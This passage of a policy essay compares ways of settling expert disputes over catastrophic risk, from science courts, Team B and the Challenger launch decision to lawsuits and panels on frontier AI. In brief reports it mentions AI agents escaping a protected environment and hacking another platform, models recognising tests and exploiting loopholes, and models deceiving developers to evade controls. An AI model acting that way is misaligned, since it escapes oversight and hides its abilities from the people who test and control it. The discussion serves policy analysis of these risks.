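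The remaining disputes were always ones that nobody could settle yet, usually because the data did not exist. Mazur therefore decided that the court did not need judges, who would only report that the question was unanswerable. He would have replaced them with a referee who helped the two sides write their lists. This would also answer the fear that the court would become a scientific supreme court. Weinberg had reached a related view by starting with questions that science could not resolve and proposing adversarial hearings for them.

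Mazur had only a handful of trials to learn from, most of them in universities, where little depended on the result. Exchanging lists also helps most when the experts have misunderstood each other, and misunderstanding was not the main problem in the adversarial collaboration on AI.

### The emergency cooling hearings

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) held something close to a science court in 1972 and 1973, although it did not use the name. If a large pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, the water escapes as steam, and an emergency system has to refill the reactor before the fuel melts. In tests on a small model in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water flowed out through the break. The AEC issued temporary safety rules in June 1971. Opponents of new plants challenged the rules in one licensing case after another, so the AEC opened a single national hearing in January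 1972.

A coalition of about 60 citizens' groups took part. Its technical advisers came from the Union of Concerned Scientists, chiefly Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist, and Daniel Ford, who had trained in economics. Neither specialized in reactor cooling, but the coalition could question the AEC's engineers under oath and request internal documents, which contained the best evidence for its case.

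The documents showed that two members of the AEC's regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had advised against the temporary rules because they thought the agency did not understand emergency cooling well enough. Researchers from the government's Oak Ridge laboratory testified that they also doubted the calculations, and one of them named other specialists who agreed. The hearing revealed to the public that the dispute was partly among the government's own experts, not only between them and a group of outsiders.

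The hearing lasted 125 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of testimony. In December 1973 the AEC adopted stricter rules, which lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the fuel's metal casing in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and required more cautious assumptions in the calculations. The critics thought these changes were far too small. They also had reason to object to the AEC as judge, because it was responsible for promoting nuclear power.

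Later experiments mostly favored the engineers who had expected the cooling to work. Starting in December 1978, researchers in Idaho drained a small working reactor to imitate a broken pipe. The emergency water reached the core, and the fuel stayed cooler than the official methods predicted. In 1988 the NRC allowed reactor owners to use more realistic calculations, because research had shown that the 1973 methods overestimated the temperatures.

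The critics had still been right about the state of the evidence in 1972. The AEC was relying on calculations that nobody had checked against a realistic test, so its confidence was unjustified even if it guessed the outcome correctly. The hearing exposed this uncertainty, but resolving it took several more years and tests in a reactor.

Both sides also concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, which was the accident the rules covered, rather than on the kind of small leak that led to the Three Mile Island accident. Cross-examination can thoroughly test the answers to a question without showing that it is the wrong question.

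### Team B

In 1976 the CIA let a group of outsiders compete with its own analysts. Some of President Ford's outside advisers on intelligence thought the agency was underestimating the Soviet Union. Their complaint was reasonable, because in the 1960s American intelligence had repeatedly predicted fewer long-range missiles than the Soviets then built. The CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to give outside panels the same secret evidence his analysts had and let them draw their own conclusions.

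Two of the three panels studied technical questions: the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the strength of Soviet air defenses. The third studied Soviet strategic aims and is the one people usually mean by "Team B". Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired it, and its members and advisers included retired generals and the former arms negotiator Paul Nitze. They acknowledged in their report that organizers had chosen them because they took a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did.

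Pipes's panel accused the CIA of counting weapons while ignoring what the Soviets wanted them for. It concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking superiority and preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. Some of its claims were specific enough to check:

- It expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. They had about 235.
- It found no evidence that the Soviets could detect American submarines by some method other than sound. It suggested that they might therefore have deployed such a system secretly. No system that threatened American submarines has come to light.

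The reasoning about submarines was worse than the forecast about bombers. If a lack of evidence for a weapon is taken as a sign that it is hidden, no observation can lower the estimate. Officials should treat this kind of argument as a warning sign, whichever side makes it.

The panel's broader claim about Soviet aims is harder to judge. Soviet military writers discussed how to fight a nuclear war, and Warsaw Pact plans released since the Cold War include heavy use of nuclear weapons. But a 1995 study for the Pentagon, based on interviews with former Soviet officers and officials, found that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how much the fear of nuclear war restrained Soviet leaders. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and intelligence analyst, concluded that almost all the panel's criticisms of the CIA had proved wrong.

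In 1989 the CIA reviewed its own estimates from 1974 to 1986 and found that every one had overstated how quickly the Soviets would modernize their nuclear forces. The official view in 1976 therefore already overstated the threat, and the organizers had recruited a team to argue that the threat was even greater. A rival team that thought the threat exaggerated would have been more useful, but nobody appointed one. In 1978 the Senate's intelligence committee similarly said that the choice of team members had made the outcome predictable.

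Choosing members for their opinions can be reasonable. Kantrowitz also wanted committed advocates, but on both sides and with neutral judges. In the Team B exercise, fairly junior CIA analysts had to defend their draft against prominent and practiced debaters, and no independent panel decided who had the better evidence. The official estimate then became gloomier, and newspapers reported Team B's conclusions within weeks. Bush could have learned from the exercise what the strongest pessimistic case looked like, but not whether it was right.

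### Suing to stop a collider

Unlike the science court, a court of law can force an unwilling opponent to appear, and its judges usually have no stake in the outcome. But before ruling on a risk, a judge must decide whether the court has power over the dispute (jurisdiction) and whether the person suing has suffered or faces an injury that the court can remedy (standing). The suits against the Large Hadron Collider at CERN failed before any judge ruled on whether it might destroy the Earth.

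In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop work on the Large Hadron Collider until American agencies had reviewed its dangers under environmental law. That law applies only to major federal actions. The United States had paid for less than a tenth of the construction and did not control the project, so in September the judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. In August 2010, when the collider had already been running for months, an appeals court upheld the dismissal, ruling that Wagner had shown only a speculative fear of harm and therefore lacked standing.

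Legal challenges in Europe also failed. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order in 2008. As an international organization, CERN has legal immunity in its host countries, so a German woman living in Zurich tried to make the German government intervene through its vote on CERN's council. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected her complaint in 2010. It held that a person must give a coherent account of how the experiment could cause the feared harm, even if that harm is the destruction of the Earth, and that general distrust of physics is not enough.

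The German ruling came closest to dealing with the risk, because it stated a burden of proof. That burden is a sensible minimum, since otherwise anyone could stop an experiment by imagining a disaster. But it gives a judge no guidance when the account of a possible disaster is coherent and experts disagree about how likely the disaster is.

### Johnson's method for judges

The law professor Eric Johnson tried to fill this gap in *The Black Hole Case*. American judges who consider a temporary halt normally weigh the strength of the case, the harm on each side and the public interest. The end of the world would outweigh any harm from delay, so a judge who applies this test literally might stop an experiment over a tiny probability of catastrophe. But deferring to the physicists gives people no protection if the physicists are wrong, and nearly every expert on the subject had some connection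 to the project or to colleagues working on it.

Johnson proposed that judges examine how people had produced the assurance of safety, without evaluating the physics itself. A judge could ask how settled the underlying theory is, and whether earlier assurances had to change when the theory changed, as those about black holes did. The judge could also look for signs of careless work and ask whether the reviewers' careers, loyalties or shared beliefs might have led them to overlook a danger.

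A lawyer can investigate these questions with documents and cross-examination, and the emergency cooling hearings suggest that the answers can be revealing. The answers help a judge estimate the chance that the argument is wrong, but not the chance of a catastrophe if it is. Almost any new field also has changing theories and reviewers who know one another, so a judge who treated these signs as sufficient reason to stop research could block much that is harmless.

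### The 2026 suit against AI developers

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable AI systems, and from letting AI systems independently direct research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

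The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts order businesses to stop unlawful or unfair practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful. Two are attempts to build AI that improves itself and AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The other three are the release of systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers, and systems that can escape their developers' control. The groups also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, an old legal category for harm to the health or comfort of a whole community.

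The advocacy groups suing AI companies have prepared for the problem that ended the collider suits. A private plaintiff under California's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that an organization can qualify if it had to divert staff time and other resources to respond to the practice. The groups say the harms AI threatens forced them to do this, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They therefore do not need to prove that a future catastrophe will injure them in particular. They can also point to past events. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked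 another company's platform.

The most unusual part of the suit is that the nonprofits use the people they are suing as their experts. Opponents of the collider had to find scientists who would contradict almost all of particle physics. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Elon Musk of SpaceX has said that AI could cause "civilization destruction". A Google DeepMind paper mentions harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The nonprofits also cite a stock-market filing in which Anthropic warned that an AI catastrophe might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover.

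This makes it awkward for the companies to dismiss the danger as fantasy. A judge can give extra weight to a statement that goes against the speaker's interest, and Goldman's layperson could reason the same way. But the quotations are weaker evidence than they seem. Some are old or offhand, including a 2015 remark by Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". Amodei's 25 percent is a personal judgment about the whole future of AI, and he did not define "badly" or say how much of the risk came from his own company. A court order also might not reduce the risk, since developers outside the suit could continue.

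A science court would have left that last question to politicians. A California judge hearing this kind of claim normally sits without a jury and would have to decide both the facts and the remedy, including whether to halt a major industry that the federal government has chosen not to regulate heavily. In September, before this case, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* consulted lawyers who were skeptical that anyone could sue over an AI catastrophe before it happened.

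As of November 13, the day after the case was filed, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes two other efforts that ask for less than a complete halt. Eight states want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. Florida asked a judge in September to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion was still pending in mid-November. A judge could grant Florida's request without deciding how likely a catastrophe is, because it would mainly let someone outside the company examine the evidence.

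## Panels that report disagreement: artificial intelligence

A government can ask a panel of experts to set out what they agree on, what they dispute and why. Unlike a judge at a hearing, the panel doesn't have to rule for one side. It leaves the choice to officials, who see the dissenters' reasons as well as the majority's. But someone has to decide which disputes to include and how to word them, and members who want to agree may describe a serious disagreement so mildly that readers miss it. California, a group of about 30 countries and the United Nations have all set up panels of this kind on AI.

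### Two Turing Award winners against a third

Officials cannot use credentials to choose between the experts who disagree about AI's risks. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio think AI could escape human control and might even cause human extinction. LeCun thinks this fear is badly mistaken, and so does Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning research team.

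LeCun argues that language models cannot plan or understand the physical world well enough to be dangerous in this way, and that engineers will learn to control more capable machines as they build them. Ng compares AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and wants governments to regulate its uses instead of the technology itself. Hinton and Bengio answer that AI is improving quickly, that nobody knows how to make it reliably do what its designers intend, and that people might not be able to regain control after losing it. The two sides disagree about how AI will develop and who should bear the burden of proof.

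In October 2025, Hinton and Bengio signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Both also see some hope. Hinton has suggested that designers might make AI care about people, and Bengio has founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop AI that has no goals of its own. LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 to start a company to pursue a different kind of AI, because he considers language models a dead end. Ng said in July 2025 that he was disappointed Congress had not stopped the states from regulating AI.

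Recent progress is evidence against the prediction that language models would stall. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) records that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026. LeCun could reply that skill at mathematics does not show that a system can plan in the physical world.

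### From a vetoed bill to a disclosure law in California

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass deaths or comparable harm, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. Hinton and Bengio signed a letter calling the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. LeCun and Ng opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose ImageNet collection of labeled pictures had helped start the modern boom in AI. Li argued that the bill would hold developers responsible for what others did with their models, which would discourage them from sharing models that academic researchers needed.

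Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but thought a model's cost was a poor measure of its danger, since a small, specialized model might be just as harmful. His objection was to the bill's design, so it did not settle the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun.

Newsom then asked Li to help develop an alternative, together with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, dean of Berkeley's computing college. The Governor of California (2025) described their task as an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of the most advanced models and their risks. Li was a known opponent of the bill, so choosing her invited the same criticism that Team B had drawn, that the choice of members determined the result. She also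 had a financial interest as co-founder of an AI company whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had campaigned against SB 1047.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the group published in June 2025, added to Li's objections. It said that the evidence of risks from AI-assisted weapons and loss of control had grown since the veto. It also accepted evidence about harms that had not yet happened, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. The group was uncertain whether the people who feared the most extreme harms were right, but wrote that if they were, the consequences of doing nothing would be extremely serious.

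The group recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", according to Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*. It did not propose a specific law, but under its approach developers would publish how they tested for dangers and report harmful incidents, and outside researchers would get legal protection when they tested models in good faith. People who disagreed about the danger could accept these measures for different reasons, as biologists at Asilomar had accepted weakened bacteria. Someone who expected a disaster would get earlier warning of it, and a skeptic could find out fairly easily whether the warnings were justified.

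Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, to follow the group's advice, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | The group's advice | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish one | Disclose safety practices | Write, follow and publish one |
| Dangerous incidents | Report within 72 hours | Create a reporting system | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
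| Outside checks | Annual audit | Encourage and protect outside testing | Disclose any use of outside evaluators |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not recommended | Not required |

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. Wiener had included independent audits in an earlier version but removed them before the final vote. Most of the group's ideas about disclosure became law, but outsiders gained little power to check what developers disclosed.

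Newsom's procedure replaced an argument about restricting AI with an agreement to collect information. This was useful because the experts disagreed partly about facts that nobody had yet gathered. The procedure did not settle whether AI might cause a catastrophe, and if Hinton and Bengio are right, California also gave up safeguards that it may need before the information is collected.

### How the International AI Safety Report is written

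In November 2023, governments at a summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned a report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Bengio became its chair. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gives the rules for the first edition:

1. Bengio appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers.
2. An advisory panel, with one expert nominated by each participating government and one by the United Nations, comments on drafts.
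3. Bengio and the staff try to get the panel to agree. If they fail, he decides.
4. Panel members see a nearly final version and can ask for their differing views to appear in a footnote or an appendix.

The rules also require the writers to explain where and why experts disagree, including experts outside the project. The UK government said the principles drew on those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. But governments approve the climate panel's main summary line by line, while Bengio has the final say over the AI report's scope, writers and wording. Governments therefore cannot remove findings they dislike, but the report depends heavily on his judgment, and he has taken a side in the dispute.

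The reports contain little formal dissent. The interim edition of May 2024 has a single page headed "Differing views", and neither later edition lists such a section in its contents. The writers may have satisfied most objections during drafting, or panel members may have seen little point in recording them. The rules let only panel members record dissent, so a writer who lost an argument had no guaranteed way to tell readers.

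### Loss of control in successive editions

The report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Its interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio et al., 2024), said that researchers disagreed about how likely this and several other risks were. It attributed the disagreement to different expectations about how fast AI would improve, what society would do to limit the risks, and how well those efforts would work. An official could use this explanation to look for the questions whose answers would change the researchers' views.

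In the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), Bengio and 95 other experts described the division more fully. They broadly agreed that existing AI could not yet cause a loss of control. Some thought a loss of control in the next several years was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others thought it was fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

In the later edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) again concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, but reported that the systems were improving in relevant ways, such as working without supervision. Models also more often told tests from real use and found loopholes in tests, which might hide dangerous abilities from testers. The executive summary describes this evidence but no longer says how experts divide over the likelihood of losing control, although its next paragraph explains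 why economists disagree about jobs. An official who read only the two summaries would learn more about the evidence from the later one, but less about the dispute.

The annual editions also go out of date quickly. Work on the 2025 edition ended on December 5, 2024. Before it appeared, OpenAI announced results from its o3 model, and Bengio added a note saying that o3 had done well on a reasoning test that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025. The escape of AI agents at OpenAI that the nonprofits cite in their lawsuit happened five months after that edition was published. Evidence of this kind might change an official's mind, even though the escape did not meet the report's definition of a loss of control.

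### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025, according to Minkara of the UN's information center in Washington. In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, 2026). Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. The panel's mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreement without recommending policies.

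Governments could not agree on detailed rules for how the UN's AI panel should work, so they adopted a vague resolution, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed publishing notes of dissent and letting an advisory council approve reports by a two-thirds vote if it could not reach consensus. Unlike a vote alone, notes of dissent would show officials what the minority thought and not only that there was one.

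The panel published a preliminary report on July 1, 2026, three months after its first meeting. The panel handled disagreement best in economics. Its members wrote that cautious forecasters expect AI to add less than 1 percent to productivity over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold and wages fall sharply. They also cited a survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters in which most of the disagreement remained even when everyone assumed the same rate of AI progress. The participants mainly disagreed about how labor markets would absorb AI. So an official who wanted better forecasts of AI's economic effects would learn more from studying employers and workers than from another forecast of AI's abilities.

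The panel did not do the same for loss of control. It wrote that the risk "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act, and that reliable ways of controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. It left out the arguments of scientists such as LeCun, who doubt that the danger is realistic, and did not include loss of control among its seven examples of subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. In a disclaimer, the members say that they broadly agree with the findings but do not each have to endorse every point. Readers cannot tell who rejected which point, or why.

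### Do the reports hide disagreement?

A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the panel had smoothed over disagreements it was supposed to document. They wanted it to explain how it decides when members disagree, present competing views with the reasons for each, and state how confident it is in each finding. Dignum had served on the body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism is hard to dismiss as hostility to the project.

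The critics also thought the emphasis on advanced AI and catastrophe matched the research interests of some prominent members, while existing harms and inequalities got much less attention. This seems overstated, since the panel wrote at length about neglected languages, sexual deepfakes, children's safety and unequal access to computing power. But the critics were right that the panel had not explained how it chose or ranked its subjects, so readers could not check whether members' interests had influenced the choice.

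The panel's best defense is that it wrote this preliminary report quickly, before consulting widely. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027. The panel's members have also promised not to take instructions from any government. Haste may explain why the report says little about dissent, but the panel still needs a rule for recording dissent.

A more specific concern about the International AI Safety Report is Bengio's influence. Hinton was a senior adviser to the 2025 and 2026 editions, while neither LeCun nor Ng is listed as a contributor to any edition. The 2026 edition also narrowed its subject to risks from the most advanced AI, the risks that worry Bengio most. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, explaining that careful analysis was most useful where uncertainty was greatest and that the UN panel would cover broader concerns.

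Several facts count against the charge that the report simply gives Bengio's view. Arvind Narayanan, who thinks estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable for policy, was a senior adviser to all three editions, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor helped write the last two. Reviewers from companies including Meta, where LeCun worked until recently, commented on drafts. The 2025 edition plainly stated that some experts found loss of control implausible. Bengio's power over the report seems a good reason to publish the panel's objections, but the wording on loss of control does not show that he has misused that power.

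The panels also overlap. At least five of the UN panel's 40 members, including Bengio, had worked on the International AI Safety Report, and the UN panel cites that report repeatedly. Both panels describe the same "evidence dilemma", in which officials must either act on weak evidence or risk waiting until it is too late. Bommasani, one of the two lead writers of California's report, worked on all three editions of the international report. By Goldman's test of independence, an official should not count agreement among the three panels as three separate confirmations.

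All three panels also leave officials, such as governors or ministers, free to ignore the disagreement and adopt one side's view without saying so. In 2022 Phillips-Robins proposed a partial remedy for US agencies, an annual report that would give expert estimates of catastrophic risks, the uncertainty in those estimates, and the agency's plans. Officials who had to publish their reasons would find it harder to choose an expert just because that expert's view suited them.

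### Laws that produce evidence for the next dispute

Panels can report only the evidence they can see. AI developers know far more about their systems than anyone else, and the UN panel found that government experts mostly receive the test results that developers choose to share. Disclosure laws could give later panels better evidence.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report incidents, some of which bear directly on the dispute between Hinton and LeCun. For example, developers must report a model that deceives them to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The reports are confidential, but from 2027 a state office must publish an anonymous summary each year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report serious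 incidents. In the European Union, providers of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk will also have to report serious incidents.

The value of these reports depends on how many incidents developers notice. Suppose a worried expert thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a serious deception somewhere in the industry next year, and a skeptic thinks there is a 5 percent chance. If developers would notice every case, a year without a report should nearly double the odds that the skeptic is right (0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9). If they would notice only a fifth of cases, the worried expert should see a 10 percent chance of a report and the skeptic a 1 percent chance, so a year without one would raise the skeptic's odds by only a tenth (0.99 ÷ 0.9 = 1.1). In either case, a genuine report would multiply the odds that the worried expert is right by ten. Officials therefore need to know how closely developers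 are looking before they treat a lack of reports as reassuring.

Outside auditors could help estimate the share of incidents that AI developers miss. Illinois passed the first state law requiring annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. If auditors only confirm that a company followed its own safety plan, officials will learn little about whether the plan is adequate. Auditors could estimate the share of missed incidents by also planting misbehavior and testing whether the company's monitoring catches it.

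## Overriding and removing dissenters: the Space Shuttle and the Oppenheimer hearing

The people in charge of a project can also end a dispute without testing anyone's estimate, by adopting the figure that lets the work continue or removing the expert who objects. NASA's managers relied on a very low estimate of the space shuttle's risk until the *Challenger* accident in 1986. The Atomic Energy Commission removed Robert Oppenheimer as an adviser in 1954, after he opposed a crash program for the hydrogen bomb.

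### Where NASA's 1 in 100,000 came from

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift each shuttle, and nobody could shut them down once they were lit. Officials could consult a long record of how often such rockets fail. Louis Ullian, the safety officer at the launch range, counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. According to Feynman, mature rockets might fail once in 50 flights and very carefully inspected ones less than once in 100, but a rate of 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. Because each shuttle used two boosters, the risk per flight was twice the risk for a single booster.

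NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, and they seem to have treated a goal as an estimate. The agency's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told Congress after the Challenger accident that the figure was a "design objective" based on engineering judgment. In a 1985 safety study, NASA wrote that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Richard Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

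NASA had distrusted risk calculations since the 1960s. Jones (2021) writes in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that one study gave the Apollo moon program less than a 5 percent chance of success. NASA's administrator feared that such numbers "could do irreparable harm", and the agency stopped producing them. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) are more sympathetic to NASA in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, explaining that the Apollo figures were far too pessimistic because analysts had combined cautious estimates for each part instead of realistic ones. NASA therefore had good reason to reject those figures, but no good reason to replace them with a figure that nobody had calculated.

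The few risk studies of the shuttle before 1986 did not correct the mistake. NASA told the analysts to use its own experts' opinions as data, and those experts put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight. The studies then put the chance of losing a shuttle at one in several thousand. Much of this apparent outside support for NASA's confidence was based on NASA's own opinion.

Estimates for the shuttle's main engines differed in the same way. Managers said 1 in 100,000, engineers at the manufacturer said 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. Years of official reviews had not brought out the disagreement between NASA's engineers and managers, but Feynman revealed it in a few minutes during the accident investigation. He asked three NASA engineers and a manager to write down the chance that the engines would cause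 a flight to fail. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it, and when Feynman pressed him, he said 1 in 100,000.

### Launching plutonium

The estimates also affected people on the ground. NASA planned to launch two spacecraft, Galileo and Ulysses, from the shuttle in 1986 with about 50 pounds of plutonium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Cargo Seen Risky for Shuttle Flights*. The White House relied on a panel from NASA, the Energy Department and the Pentagon to estimate the danger of such launches.

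The panel estimated the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 1,000, based on the record of 1,903 solid-rocket launches. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed* reported that the panel's chairmen raised the difference between their estimate and NASA's with the agency several times, but "couldn't stretch the historical data" to match NASA's figure. The two sides were apparently still arguing when *Challenger* broke up.

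Outside analysts also disagreed with each other. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) lists one early prediction that the chance of losing a shuttle was 1 in 35 and another that it was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The familiar contrast between engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 leaves out a wide range of estimates in between.

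After the accident, NASA had to pay for an independent study before it could launch Galileo. The analysts' median estimate of the chance of a shuttle failure was 1 in 78, but they concluded that the plutonium posed little risk to the public. Galileo flew in 1989. In this case, a realistic figure did not cause the harm NASA had feared.

### The night before the launch

Each booster came in sections, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint against hot gas. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed them. On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26 degrees Fahrenheit at launch the next morning, far colder than on any earlier flight. Engineers at Thiokol were alarmed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later took testimony about the teleconference that followed:

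1. At about 8:45 p.m., Thiokol's engineers presented their case. Roger Boisjoly explained that cold rubber would be stiffer and slower to seal, like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The coldest O-rings so far, at 53 degrees, had let the most soot past the first seal. Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53 degrees.
2. NASA officials objected. Someone pointed out that soot had also leaked on a flight at 75 degrees. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters, thought the data gave no new reason to distrust the joint. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection.
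3. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then made the decision.
4. At about 11 p.m., Thiokol told NASA that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior at Marshall, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

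Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were ready, but during the evening the burden of proof was reversed. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund testified, and he said he did not notice the reversal until days later. When NASA officials asked Boisjoly to quantify his fear, he could not. The engineers were claiming only that cold made a failure more likely. Feynman pointed out at the hearing that they could never have proved the seals would fail, because even on the day of the accident, five of the six joints of this type held.

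They had better evidence for that claim than they used. Two flights came up repeatedly in the argument, one at 53 degrees and one at 75. When the Presidential Commission looked at the whole record, it found heat damage or soot at the O-rings on all three launches below 61 degrees but on only four of the 21 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all three cold launches would be among the seven affected flights would have been only about 2 percent.

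In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the same flight record to estimate the chance of a catastrophic joint failure. They put it at 13 percent or more at 31 degrees and about 2 percent at 60 degrees. People on the teleconference could therefore have tested the main factual dispute with data they already had, but nobody plotted damage against temperature for every flight.

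The engineers' reasons also never reached the people who made the final decision. Reinartz chose not to tell the next level of management. At about 11:30 p.m. he and Mulloy called Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program, to warn him that rough seas were keeping ships away from the area where the boosters would fall. They did not mention the O-rings, because Mulloy considered that question settled at his own level. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore and the launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on January 28, killing all seven people on board.

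### Vaughan's explanation

The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer", and that managers at Marshall tended to keep serious problems to themselves. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, this interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* that the gradual acceptance of O-ring damage explains the launch better than the idea that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives and silenced anyone who objected. After years of studying the records, she found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. Engineers and managers had examined the damaged O-rings after earlier flights, found an explanation and judged the damage acceptable. Each time, this made slightly worse damage easier to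 accept on the next flight. Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance*.

The testimony gives her considerable support. One of Boisjoly's own charts that night included Thiokol's reasons for considering it safe to keep flying with the flawed joint. Aldrich found that the booster project had not classified O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so nobody had to send him a report each time it happened. Feynman described the same habit of accepting erosion. Hot gas had once eroded an O-ring by a third of its radius, and officials said this left a safety factor of three. He replied that if a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack at all.

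Some facts fit the commission's explanation better than Vaughan's. Mulloy had waived a launch restriction on the joint for six flights in a row, and Aldrich and Moore did not know the restriction existed. Reinartz's deputy, Judson Lovingood, had suggested warning Aldrich about the teleconference. Vaughan seems right about why so many capable people had let the shuttle fly with the joint for years, but individual choices also kept that night's argument from reaching Aldrich.

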